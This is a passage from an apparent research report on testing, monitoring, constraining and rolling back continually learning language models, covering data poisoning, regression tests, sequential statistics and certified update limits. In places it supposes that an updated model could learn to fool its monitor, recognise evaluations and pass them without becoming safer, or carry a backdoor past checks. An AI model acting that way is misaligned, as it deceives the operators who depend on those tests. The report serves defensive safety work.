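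Even a good filter is also hard to use when attacks are rare. Suppose a product collects 100,000 examples a day, of which 10 are poisoned. Its filter catches 90% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Every day it will flag 9 poisoned examples and about 1,000 clean ones, too many for a small team to read carefully. Discarding everything flagged would lose only about 1% of the data, but filters tend to wrongly flag unusual material, so the model might stop learning from, say, legitimate questions about computer security. One poisoned example a day would still get through, or 250 in a little over eight months.

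Waiting before training would make the data easier to check, because a day's examples reveal patterns that one example cannot. But live reinforcement learning needs user reactions to the current version of the model, and Cursor designed its short update cycles to get them. After a day's delay, the reactions would be to a version about five updates old. Nobody has settled how long a live system can delay training to allow better checking.

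The essay proposes withholding the update whenever a monitor, a second model that reviews the agent's work, rejects an output. This is sensible, but it works only if the monitor recognises the fault and the agent never learns from the monitor's scores, since training on them would teach it to get past the monitor. Backdoors are harder to catch because an output can look normal to a monitor that doesn't know the trigger. Souly and colleagues and Hillel and colleagues both call for more work on defences. On a phone, the monitor would also have to run on the owner's battery, with no staff to review what it flags.

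## How to test a model that keeps changing

Filters miss some bad data, and harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so an operator has to test the updated model as well as inspect the data. A test result applies only to the weights tested, so after each update the operator must test again or have good reason to believe that the old result still holds.

### When a test result expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Security researchers with legitimate reasons for discussing vulnerabilities teach it how to exploit them. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have legitimate reasons too, so training that rewards user satisfaction makes the assistant refuse less often. After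 six months, its safety report no longer describes the model people are using.

In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk she updated in 2026, Chan reaches the same conclusion about model cards, the documents in which developers publish test results at release. She adds that current evaluations cost too much to run continuously.

The Oxford essay says that an evaluation of a learning model has a half-life, but nobody has measured one. The fine-tuning experiments show that a single harmless update can make a safety result out of date, although some updates did no measurable damage. An old test result therefore still has some value but doesn't show how long it will remain valid.

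### When an operator can test every update

An operator can avoid much of this problem by updating in steps. The operator tests each new version while it stays fixed, and releases it to users only if it passes. Cursor already works this way. The Oxford essay accepts that a test of a fixed version remains valid until the next update.

This works when the tests finish before the next update is due and one set of results covers many users. It fails when there are many separate models. Chan asks her audience to imagine every Fortune 500 company updating its own model every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues agree that testing after every step would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately from each user.

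Small losses can add up even when an operator tests every update. If an update passes as long as it scores no more than half a point below the previous version, the score can fall 20 points over 40 updates without any of them failing. The operator should compare each candidate with the original release as well as the version in use.

### Regressions that an average hides

Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 820. The update may have fixed 20 answers and broken none, or fixed 80 and broken 60. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, calls a change from right to wrong a negative flip. The negative flip rate is

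$$\text{NFR} = \Pr(\text{new version wrong}\mid\text{old version right}),$$

which is 0% in the first case and 60 out of 800, or 7.5%, in the second. Regression testing looks for these losses by running both versions on the same questions.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips, which are problems the old model solved but the new one failed, in five upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of the HumanEval programming problems included in the analysis. Each upgrade produced 10 to 17 negative flips, at least 8% of the problems the old model had solved. On MBPP, another programming test, each upgrade's negative flips made up at least 5.7%.

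One flip came from a school math problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday. Qwen2.5 correctly calculated her weekly income as $7,425. Qwen3 answered $2,925, the pay for 13 classes, so it seems to have counted only one weekday. These upgrades were whole new versions. A small daily update would probably flip fewer answers, but the operator would face new flips every day.

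A regression test needs questions close to whatever the update changed. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) edits a fact and then tests up to 30 facts at each of five distances from it, where distance is the number of links between two facts. It keeps only facts the model had right before the edit. Another 50 unrelated questions test whether the model has deteriorated generally, although so few questions can detect a collapse more easily than a loss of a few points.

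The operator should also test the complete system, because replacing the search component can cause regressions even if the model's weights stay the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined questions for which a new search system lost a relevant passage that the old one had found. Across three replacements, only 15% to 21% of these losses turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, the model had already answered incorrectly. Counting lost passages would therefore greatly overstate the damage to users.

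### Shadow runs and staged release

Prepared questions only approximate what users ask. In a shadow run, the operator sends copies of real requests to the new version and compares its answers with the current version's, without showing users the new ones. This can reveal unexpected refusals or broken formatting at no risk to users. But the operator pays for two answers to each copied request, learns nothing about how users would react to the new answers, and can't let an agent send the emails it writes.

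The next step is to release the version to a small share of users. This limits the harm from a fault but also makes a rare fault harder to find. Suppose a product has a million conversations a day, and the operator uses the new version for 1% of them. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would occur once a day on average, and not at all on 37% of days. When it does occur, somebody still has to recognise it, and as the GPT-4o case showed, users' reactions may not help.

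Staged release takes time, which conflicts with frequent updating. An operator who releases a checkpoint every five hours can watch each one for only a few hours before replacing it. On phones, where each device has a different model, a manufacturer can use staged release to test a training procedure but not the individual models.

### Monitoring without correct answers

After release, the operator rarely knows the right answer to a user's question, but it can still track how often the model refuses, how long its answers are and how confident it is. A change in these figures can come from the model or from its users. If refusals fall by a third in a week, the update may have made the model less likely to refuse dangerous questions, or users may have asked fewer of them. The operator can distinguish these by running the original release on a sample of the same requests, because a change in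 what users ask would affect both versions.

Sheng and Lu tested whether such signals could identify the individual answers that an upgrade had broken. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every upgrade, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

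Some signals remained informative even when the researchers ignored which old answers were correct. Sheng and Lu therefore propose sending the riskiest questions back to the old model. This is promising but so far only a proof of concept. It also requires access to the models' internal probabilities and enough memory to run both versions, which a phone may not have.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

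Suppose an operator wants to know what share of harmful requests a new version answers. It tests $n$ requests and observes a rate $\hat p$, while the true rate is $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the test makes the model look much safer than it is:

$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\epsilon)\le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

If the operator accepts an error probability of $\alpha$, it needs

$$n=\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

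tests. For a margin $\epsilon$ of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 15,000. The 520 harmful requests that Bach and colleagues used to measure the effect of harmless training data give a margin of 5.4 points, which is enough to detect the damage they found but too wide for detecting small changes.

The 5% chance of error applies to each update separately. An operator that updates daily and wants at most a 5% chance of any such error in a year can divide the 5% by 365. Each update then needs about 44,500 tests, or 16 million over the year. The number per update only triples because it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$, whereas halving the margin would quadruple it.

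Hoeffding's inequality holds for any true rate, so it requires more tests than necessary when harmful answers are rare. If a model with a true rate of 1% answers 299 random requests, the chance that none of the answers is harmful is just under 5%. Finding no harmful answers in 299 tests therefore supports the claim that the rate is below 1%. If the 5% allowance is shared over 365 updates, each update needs 886 such tests. An operator that expects almost no failures can therefore run far fewer than 15,000 tests. However, ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no harmful answers for a single update.

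These figures assume that the operator draws test requests independently from the kind it cares about. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests. The result is also a poor guide to how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker will keep looking for requests that work instead of sending random ones.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

In these calculations, the operator decides the number of tests in advance, but in practice people want to look at the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. Ordinary tests become unreliable when used this way, because each look is another chance to be misled. An operator who ran a new test every day at the 5% significance level on an unchanged model would get about 18 false alarms a year.

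Sequential tests solve this problem with a kind of betting. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical methods, describes the test result as a bettor's winnings against a hypothesis, in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is that at least 1% of a model's answers to harmful requests are harmful. The operator starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

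$$1+\lambda(0.01-Y),$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda=0.5$, a safe answer multiplies the wealth by 1.005 and a harmful one by 0.505. If the true rate is 1% or more, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check after every answer and stop when it reaches 20.

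The table compares how many tests this takes with how many are needed when the operator decides in advance how large the test is and how many failures to allow.

| Harmful answers | Fixed-size test | Betting test, $\lambda=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 601 |
| 1 | 473 | 739 |
| 2 | 628 | 877 |

The betting test needs more answers, but the operator can continue after a harmful one. An operator who planned 299 tests and saw one harmful answer could not extend the test to 473 and keep the same guarantee. A larger bet would shorten a clean run, to 299 tests at the limit, but at that limit a single harmful answer would permanently reduce the wealth to zero.

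With betting, the allowance still has to be shared among updates. For 365 updates, the wealth has to reach 7,300 instead of 20, which takes 1,784 tests in a clean run.

In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use betting to decide whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a chosen tolerance. A question scores 1 if only the new version is right, minus 1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. When both versions give the same final answer, the score must be 0 and nobody has to check it, which makes small updates much easier to test. If two versions disagree on 1% of questions and the tolerance is 2 points, accuracy can't have changed by more than 1 point, so the operator needs no human labels.

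When people do have to check answers, their method uses another language model as a judge to decide which questions they should see. Each human label gives an estimate of the change in accuracy,

$$Z=\mu+\frac{Y-m}{r},$$

where $Y$ is now the question's score, $m$ is the judge's prediction of it, $\mu$ is the average prediction over all questions, and $r$ is how often the method picks this question compared with picking at random. A biased judge makes the test slower but does not invalidate it, because the human labels correct the estimate.

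Concentrating on questions where the judge is unsure can make the wealth grow slowly, because it requires small bets. Suppose the judge is almost certain that only the new version is right, so $m$ is close to 1, and the method picks the question a twentieth as often as it would at random. If a person then finds that only the old version was right, $Z$ falls about 40 below $\mu$. The bet has to be small enough for the wealth to survive such a result, even if it never happens.

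Zhou and colleagues therefore pick each question with a probability at least proportional to how far its score could fall below the judge's prediction. In simulations and on two sets of factual questions, their method needed fewer labels than the alternatives. A standard method that concentrates on uncertain questions needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how many labels the method would save when testing refusals.

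Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, choose each new attack based on earlier ones. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents a sequential framework that allows this without requiring auditors to specify their sampling method beforehand.

Similar methods can raise alarms after release. In *E-valuator* (2025), a second model scores each step of an agent's work, and the procedure calculates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also recommends sequential alarms for sudden shifts in refusals. But *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that E-valuator's guarantee weakens in practice because it depends on a sample of past runs. If the model has changed since those runs, the sample may no longer represent it. Pacchiardi and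 colleagues expect outdated monitors to flag behaviour that has become harmless and miss new kinds of failure.

### When testing takes longer than training

Celik and colleagues ran CaLLM's 500-chunk stream on one server GPU in 19.3 hours. Scoring the chunks before training on them took 13.9 hours, and training took 3.6. Evaluation is slow partly because the model writes its answers one token at a time, while in training it can process all the tokens of a supplied answer at once. This test-then-train scoring covered only the incoming tasks, and the run included no safety tests.

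The stream contained 20,000 examples, so scoring took about 2.5 seconds per example. At that speed, 15,000 safety tests would take more than ten hours, and 44,500 would take 31 hours, which is too long for a daily update. A company could spread the tests over several GPUs. Celik and colleagues also suggest evaluating less often, but if an operator tests only every tenth update, a fault can reach users and remain for nine more updates.

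A phone has much less energy for testing. Training on Geyko and colleagues' iPhone took about 0.04 joules per token. Running the model forward without training should take roughly a third of that, because it needs one large matrix product per layer instead of three. If each test involves 200 tokens, 15,000 tests would use about 40 kilojoules, more than three-quarters of the energy the phone could use for training on a full charge. The daily update of 10,000 tokens used 1.2 kilojoules. The tests would probably use more than this estimate, since writing answers token by token is less efficient than reading text.

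A clean run of 299 tests would use about 0.8 kilojoules by the same estimate, which a phone can supply. But each answer also has to be checked for harm. A second model could do this but would need more memory and energy, while a simple search for phrases such as "I can't" would miss an answer that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway. The phone could also send its answers to a server for checking. If the test prompts are standard, this would reveal less about the owner than sending their messages, although an overtrained model might repeat private text in its answers.

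### Small test sets and tests of consistency

An operator with little computing power can keep a few hundred prompts and run them after every update, which will catch a collapse in refusals. Reusing the same prompts is risky, however. Both Chan and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warn that a model may learn to pass the evaluations without becoming safer, particularly if the results feed into its training. It might also learn to recognise formal, systematic questions as tests and answer them more cautiously.

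A test set can become misleading even if the model never trains on it. Suppose an operator produces 20 candidates that all have a true accuracy of 80%, scores them on the same 500 questions and keeps the best. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 3 points too high by luck. At one candidate every five hours, the operator would produce all 20 in just over four days. It helps to keep a second set of questions that never influences a decision and to replace some of the test questions regularly, but new questions make scores harder to compare over time.

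Chan also suggests metamorphic tests, which check that a model behaves consistently without requiring a correct answer. A self-driving car should follow traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. An assistant that refuses a dangerous request in English should also refuse it in French. Such tests remain useful under real drift, but a model that answers every dangerous request in both languages would pass. Chan says that nobody has yet applied metamorphic tests to continual learning.

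### Inspecting the features behind refusals

Testers could also save effort by checking after each update whether the internal features that produce refusals are still present, as the Oxford essay suggests. If researchers had identified, say, 50 such features, a program could check those instead of sampling from an enormous range of prompts. It might also detect damage before the model's answers change. But the essay calls this a research gap, because existing methods describe a fixed model and researchers lack mature ways to follow features through training.

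One existing tool for such tests is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Chan reports that probes can match language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute, but that result is for models that stay fixed. An update could shift the activations so that the probe raises an alarm even though the model still refuses as before. Worse, the feature the probe reads could remain while later layers stop acting on it, so the probe would not detect the loss of refusals.

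The evidence on internal measures after an update is mixed. The overlap score that Springer and colleagues used tracked harm fairly well with full fine-tuning but not with LoRA, the method a phone or small server would probably use. A good way to test a probe would be to run it on a series of models whose refusals had been gradually weakened by harmless training, and see whether its readings changed before attack success rose.

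### Testing the course of learning

Since nobody can test every version of a personal model, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the process that produces the versions. Before release, an evaluator would run many copies of the system through long simulated histories. Some copies would follow scripts, some would talk to simulated users who react to the answers, and some would choose their own next task. At intervals the evaluator would switch off learning, run ordinary capability and safety tests, and record how the results changed. The evaluator would then estimate how often normal use leads to unsafe behaviour and how much effort an attacker would need to cause it.

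The records would also serve as training data for a monitor that uses a system's current state and its next inputs to forecast how the system will behave after learning from them. An operator could then run full tests mainly on the devices with worrying forecasts.

The forecasts may not reach far. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think the same may be true of repeated updates. If a difference of size $d_0$ grows by a factor $e^{\kappa}$ per update, a forecast stays within a tolerance $D$ for about

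$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{D}{d_0}$$

updates. Suppose differences double every ten updates and the initial measurement error is 1% of the tolerance. The forecast would be useful for about 66 updates, and measuring ten times more precisely would add only 33.

A learning system may also settle into one of several stable patterns of behaviour, depending on where it starts and what it encounters. Every simulated history might end in a harmless pattern while a rare sequence of real inputs leads to a harmful one. Testers can therefore prove that a harmful pattern exists by finding one history that leads to it, but they cannot rule one out, however many harmless histories they simulate.

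Simulated users add uncertainty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which also proposes evaluating histories, warns that simulated distress or dependence is not evidence about what happens to people. It recommends varying the order of disclosures, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises a similar difficulty with memories, doubting that evaluators can realistically imitate the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of use.

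Pacchiardi and colleagues present no experiments. The closest successful work they cite used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour would change as evidence accumulated in its context, while its weights stayed fixed. Regression tests and sequential tests are much better supported, but they apply to one candidate at a time. For weight updates, a useful first experiment would be to train two copies of a small model on almost identical streams and measure how quickly their refusals diverge.

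## Limiting what an update can change and undoing it

Tests reveal damage only after an update has caused it. An operator can limit in advance how far an update may move the weights, and for some limits there is a proof that the model will keep a particular property. So far, such proofs cover only small networks and small classifiers attached to larger networks. Operators of language models therefore still need a way to undo an update, which gets harder once they have trained later updates on top of it.

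### A region of safe weights

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region $T$ around the current weights in which every possible set of weights meets a stated requirement:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\phi(\theta',x,y)\bigr]\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\theta'\in T$$

Here $\phi$ measures the error that a model with weights $\theta'$ makes on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\delta$ is the largest average error the operator will accept. A region containing only the current weights would qualify if the model already meets the requirement, but it would allow no learning, so the method searches for a large region.

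In practice the region is a box, which gives each weight a lower and an upper limit. Suppose a classifier flags a comment as hateful when its score is above 1. For one hateful comment the score is $w_1+2w_2$, which equals 1.3 at the current weights, $w_1=0.5$ and $w_2=0.4$. The box lets $w_1$ vary from 0.4 to 0.6 and $w_2$ from 0.35 to 0.45. The lowest possible score is $0.4+2\times0.35=1.1$, so the classifier will flag this comment with any weights in the box.

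In a network with several layers, the program calculates the range of each layer's outputs and uses it as the range of the next layer's inputs. This method, called interval bound propagation, takes at most four times as much computing as running the model normally. The program repeats it for a set of examples and counts how many the model gets right even in the worst case. If that is 900 out of 1,000, accuracy on those examples can't fall below 90% anywhere in the box. For new examples of the same kind, the operator subtracts a margin given by Hoeffding's inequality, which is about 4 points for 1,000 examples at 95% confidence. The margin is valid only if the operator didn't use those examples to choose the box.

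Any update can then be made safe by projection, which moves each weight that has left the box back to the nearest limit:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\bigl(\max(\theta_i,\,l_i),\,u_i\bigr)$$

If training moves $w_1$ to 0.7 and $w_2$ to 0.38, projection returns $w_1$ to 0.6 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The guarantee doesn't depend on the training method or the data, so it holds even if an attacker wrote every training example.

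When the model learns several tasks, the operator computes a box for each and keeps the weights inside all of them, so the permitted region can only shrink. An operator who stores some examples of the earlier tasks can instead compute a new box around the latest weights, which gives the model more freedom to learn.

### Results on images, hate speech and several languages

The experiments differ a good deal in how much of the model the researchers let an update change.

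| Test | Part of the model that updates could change |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, two new digits at a time | The whole network, which had two convolutional layers and one dense layer |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, two new classes at a time | Only the classifier at the end of ResNet18 |
| Hate speech, moving to five new datasets | One linear layer that read the fixed outputs of a language model |
| Sentiment, moving from English to other languages | One linear layer, as for hate speech |

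On the digits, the method was competitive with elastic weight consolidation and learning without forgetting, neither of which gives a guarantee. When the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen, accuracy still fell as tasks accumulated. On the photographs, the method was consistently more accurate than the others at distinguishing animals from other things, but the minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved. Learning to name new classes remained very difficult for every method.

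For hate speech, the researchers ran the experiment with five language models. In each case, they first trained the linear layer on Jigsaw, a collection of labelled comments, and required it to keep a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw. The limits sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new datasets but guaranteed a useful minimum on Jigsaw. For sentiment, accuracy in the new languages was similar to that of elastic weight consolidation and occasionally better.

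A large box can still leave little room for useful learning. The search tends to widen the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, because this enlarges the box without breaking the requirement. In one test with two tasks involving digits, the network reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used a sample of the second task to decide which weights should stay free, accuracy rose to 73%, although results varied widely between runs. An operator planning support for a new language could supply such a sample, but an operator learning from a live stream often doesn't know what will come next.

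The extra computing is modest for a small network. Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Uncertainty about the weights grows as it passes through the layers. Suppose a value of 1 passes through ten layers that each multiply it by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1. The result could be anything from 0.35 to 2.59.

Interval calculations also overestimate the range, because they treat related values as if they could vary independently. Suppose a layer produces a value $h$ between 0.9 and 1.1, and a later layer calculates $h-h$. The answer is always zero, but an interval calculation subtracts the largest $h$ from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Deep and wide networks contain many related values, so the calculated range soon becomes too wide to prove anything.

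The operator can tighten it only by narrowing the box, especially in the early layers, whose effects pass through every later layer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that this may effectively freeze the early layers of a deep network. They argue that the method can in principle handle a foundation model of any size, but their experiments left the language models unchanged. The results are good evidence that an operator can safely update a small moderation filter, but not that the same could be done for a chatbot with dozens of layers.

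Even a tight bound covers only the property and data that the operator specified. A guarantee of accuracy on Jigsaw does not rule out new errors on slang that Jigsaw lacks. It also doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a trigger phrase absent from the specified data can change the output without affecting the certified accuracy. To protect refusals, the operator would have to define an error measure for free-form answers and bound it over all the text the model might generate. If drift changes the correct answers, a guarantee on last year's answers would also prevent the model from learning this year's.

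### Learning inside the rounding interval

In-cell learning works on full-sized language models, but it limits only the weights and does not guarantee how the model will behave. Each 4-bit code stands for a range of values, and the method keeps each weight within its code's range. If the codes represent values 0.1 apart, a stored weight of 0.30 stands for anything between 0.25 and 0.35. An operator can run the model with 0.33, which still rounds to 0.30. A weight of 0.37 would round to 0.40 and change the stored file.

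Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, a technical report last revised in September 2026, train only the position inside this interval. Each weight the model uses is

$$w=\hat w+m\tanh(s\,t),$$

where $\hat w$ is the stored value, $m$ is the distance to the nearer edge of the interval, $t$ is what training adjusts and $s$ is a constant. The function $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, so no amount of training can push the weight past the edge. The researchers leave 1% of the interval unused at each end, which makes $m$ 0.049 in this example. If $\tanh$ gives 0.6, the weight is about 0.329. Real 4-bit grids are unevenly spaced and have a different scale for each block of weights, but the principle is the same.

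The values of $t$ come from two narrow matrices, as in LoRA, so an update is a small separate file. For models with 27 to 31 billion weights, the file takes 0.1 to 0.4 GB. A program can verify that an update stays within the limit by rounding every weight and comparing the results with the released weights.

This check proved necessary. An early run with an 8-billion-weight model pushed thousands of weights outside their intervals because 16-bit numbers were too coarse for the narrowest intervals. Freezing the affected weights fixed this. In two other long runs, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its interval.

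An ordinary LoRA adapter, too, leaves the released file unchanged if the operator keeps the adapter separate. But in-cell learning also limits how far each weight can move and ensures that the combined model still rounds to the released weights.

### What the models learned and kept

Published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts through in-cell learning. The researchers had checked that six of these models did not already know the facts, but had not checked the three largest. On PopQA, a public test, the updated models correctly answered 78% to 88% of the questions about obscure subjects that the originals had got wrong.

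How much a model learned depended on what it already knew. The researchers taught one model about eight Python libraries, one at a time. Its score rose by 10.7 points on libraries where it started below 28%, but by only 2.7 points on the one where it started at 31.1%. The training loss fell normally in both cases, so an operator can't use it to tell whether the model has learned anything useful. It is still unknown whether a model that has learned facts about a library this way can write working programs with it.

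To test repeated updates, the researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on six successive sets of 500 invented biographical facts. With replay, half the training material for each new set came from earlier sets.

| Measure | Without replay | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first set's learned facts kept after five more updates | 19.3% | 84.8% |
| Average recall of all 3,000 facts at the end | 12.6% | 31.0% |
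| Recall of the first set when new | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| Recall of the sixth set when new | 18.2% | 18.5% |

Replay greatly improved retention, but a model trained on all 3,000 facts at once recalled 61.2% of them. Replay also used every sentence from the earlier sets, so the experiment doesn't show how well a small buffer would work. The six sets came from the same generator and used the same sentence patterns, which makes them an easier test than a stream whose subjects change.

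### Why later updates teach less

The bottom two rows of the table show a loss of plasticity. By the sixth update, the model was learning only a third as much as in the first, with or without replay.

One cause is that the available space shrinks. In most of these experiments, each update starts from where the last one left the weights, so a weight that has already moved towards one edge has less room. In a four-update run, the average room fell to about 82.5% of its previous value each time. If learning falls at the same rate, the number of facts the model can learn over an unlimited series of updates is

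$$a_1+a_1\beta+a_1\beta^2+\dots=\frac{a_1}{1-\beta},$$

where $a_1$ is the number learned in the first update and $\beta$ is the fraction of room that survives each one. The first update taught the model about 255 of 500 facts, so with $\beta=0.825$ the limit is about 1,450 facts, even before counting what it forgets.

The formula is only a rough guide, because lack of room explains less than half of the decline. Liu and colleagues also ran a version in which every update could use the whole interval, and the model still learned only half as much from the sixth set as from the first. They attribute most of the decline to $\tanh$, which flattens as a weight approaches the edge of the interval, so training barely moves the weight. In a run that tracked the weights, this happened while the average weight still had 40% as much room as after the first update.

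An operator would like a signal that the model is about to stop learning. The researchers tried using the remaining room and the average movement of the weights as signals, but neither worked reliably, so they renewed the room on a fixed schedule.

### The cost of consolidation

They call the renewal consolidation. The operator rounds the current weights to a new 4-bit file, which becomes the release for later updates, and starts again with unused intervals. In the example, a weight that has drifted from 0.30 to 0.34 over several updates is still stored as 0.30. But consolidation also recalculates each block's scale, which moves the grid and gives many weights new codes. Two consolidations changed 21% and 26% of the codes in a 1.7-billion-weight model, and about a third each time in an 8-billion-weight model.

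Across five consolidations, the average score on four standard tests fell by 0.80 points, with a standard error of 0.24. A gentler training recipe changed fewer codes, only about 1%, but test scores fell by about as much. The scales also kept growing, by a third in total over nine consolidations, and the researchers do not know whether the process can continue indefinitely.

The learning itself did much more damage. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-weight model before and after it learned six sets of facts, with replay and two consolidations.

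| Test | Release | After six updates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 78.7% | 74.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a description continues | 67.7% | 54.0% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 68.8% | 64.2% |

Each test had 600 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The HellaSwag loss is far too large to be due to chance, and 8.2 points of it came from the first 500 facts. In this run and a repeat, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But its recall of new sets fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the sixth in this run, and from 82% to 45% in the repeat. It therefore had less to retain from later sets, which makes high retention easier to achieve.

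A control run suggests that the limit on the weights does little to protect the model's abilities. Without the limit, the same six updates moved 29% of the weights outside their intervals. The HellaSwag score fell by 14.5 points, compared with 13.7 with the limit. The unlimited model also learned slightly more and did less badly on LAMBADA, a test of predicting text. Each version was run only once, so small differences mean little, but billions of small changes to the weights can add up to a large change in behaviour.

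### What an unchanged file proves

Liu and colleagues concede that "bit-identity does not transfer a certification of behaviour". An operator can recover the tested release exactly by discarding the update, but the release's test results don't apply to the updated model that people use. The operator has to test that model again in full, including its refusals and accuracy.

The rounding check would also pass an update that taught the model false facts or added a backdoor. The researchers mention known attacks that use the same rounding interval to make a model behave differently before and after quantization. In-cell learning puts its update in a separate, disclosed file, so staff at least know what to test.

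The software isn't ready for phones either. The experiments expanded the 4-bit weights to 16 or 32 bits, which cancels the memory saving, and applying the update doubled the response time. Compressing the update to two extra bits per weight kept about 90% of the learned facts in one test. A 3-billion-weight model would then need about 2.25 GB instead of 1.5 GB, but nobody has yet built software that runs the compressed form efficiently.

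### Rollback with separate files

The simplest rollback is to switch off an adapter that the operator has kept separate from the original weights. If the operator merged the adapter into the weights, subtracting it later may not restore every value, because the merged weights were rounded. The operator should therefore keep the file of original weights after merging.

Rolling back in the middle of a conversation is more complicated. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token, a model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for the earlier text. The adapter affects these results, so after a rollback they still reflect the faulty version. The system can recompute them with the restored model, but this is slow for long conversations.

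*LiveLoRA* (2026) avoids most of this work by putting adapters only in the model's last block. Everything the earlier blocks have stored then remains valid. In the last block, only one of the adapter's two matrices changes between versions, $B$ but not $A$, for both keys and values. If $u_t$ is the block's input at position $t$, changing from version 1 to version 2 alters the key there by

$$s_K R_t\bigl(B_K^{(2)}-B_K^{(1)}\bigr)A_K u_t,$$

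where $R_t$ encodes the position and $s_K$ is a constant. The system can add this correction instead of running the whole model again. The disadvantage is that an adapter confined to the last block may learn less. Text that the faulty version has already written also stays in the conversation, and the restored model will read it.

Restoring the weights doesn't remove other traces of a bad update. If the training data contained poisoned examples, some may still be in the replay buffer, and training on them would reintroduce the fault. A coding assistant may also have saved notes while running the faulty version, or collected user reactions to it. The operator has to remove or quarantine all of this data before training resumes.

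### Why one old update is hard to remove

If an operator discovers in June that the March update contained private messages, a full rollback would remove that update but also discard what the model learned in April and May, which the operator may want to keep. The later updates depend on the March change, which complicates subtracting it alone.

A model with a single weight shows why. The weight starts at 0, and the March update moves it to 0.6. The weight that best fits the April data is 1.0, so the April update adds 0.4. Subtracting the March update then leaves a weight of 0.4, whereas training on the April data without the March update would have given 1.0.

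The same thing happens in a full model. Let $u_1$ be the first update's change to the weights and suppose the second update is a single training step. Its gradient depends on where the weights were, so removing $u_1$ leaves an error of roughly

$$-\eta H_2u_1,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_2$ describes how the second update's gradient changes as the weights move. The error is zero only if the first update didn't affect what the second one had to learn. With many steps and many later updates, there is no simple formula for it.

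In-cell learning also has this problem when updates follow one another. Each update starts from where the last one ended, so the operator can restore the previous state by discarding the latest file but can't withdraw an older update separately.

Updates are easier to remove if the operator trains each one separately, starting from the same release. Liu and colleagues tried this with $K$ "writers", each adding facts from different subjects. They limited each writer to $1/K$ of the allowed change, so the sum of the updates always stays inside the intervals, and trained each update to affect other subjects as little as possible. The operator can subtract any one update exactly. With two writers, the combined model recalled 86.6% of the facts, down from 92.9% when each update ran alone. With four, it recalled 50.7% overall and only 2.6% of one writer's facts. With eight, it recalled almost none.

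Keeping the updates separate therefore doesn't stop them from interfering when they run together. CaLLM avoids this by switching on only one at a time. The operator can then delete one customer's adapter without affecting the others, as long as no other adapter was trained on the deleted one's outputs.

### Removing data by retraining

The surest way to remove data from the middle of a sequence of updates is to return to the last checkpoint before the model was trained on it and repeat the later updates without it. Researchers call the goal exact unlearning, which *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes as making the model indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch on the reduced data. According to the paper, retraining is too expensive for models with billions of weights, because the data may have been part of pre-training.

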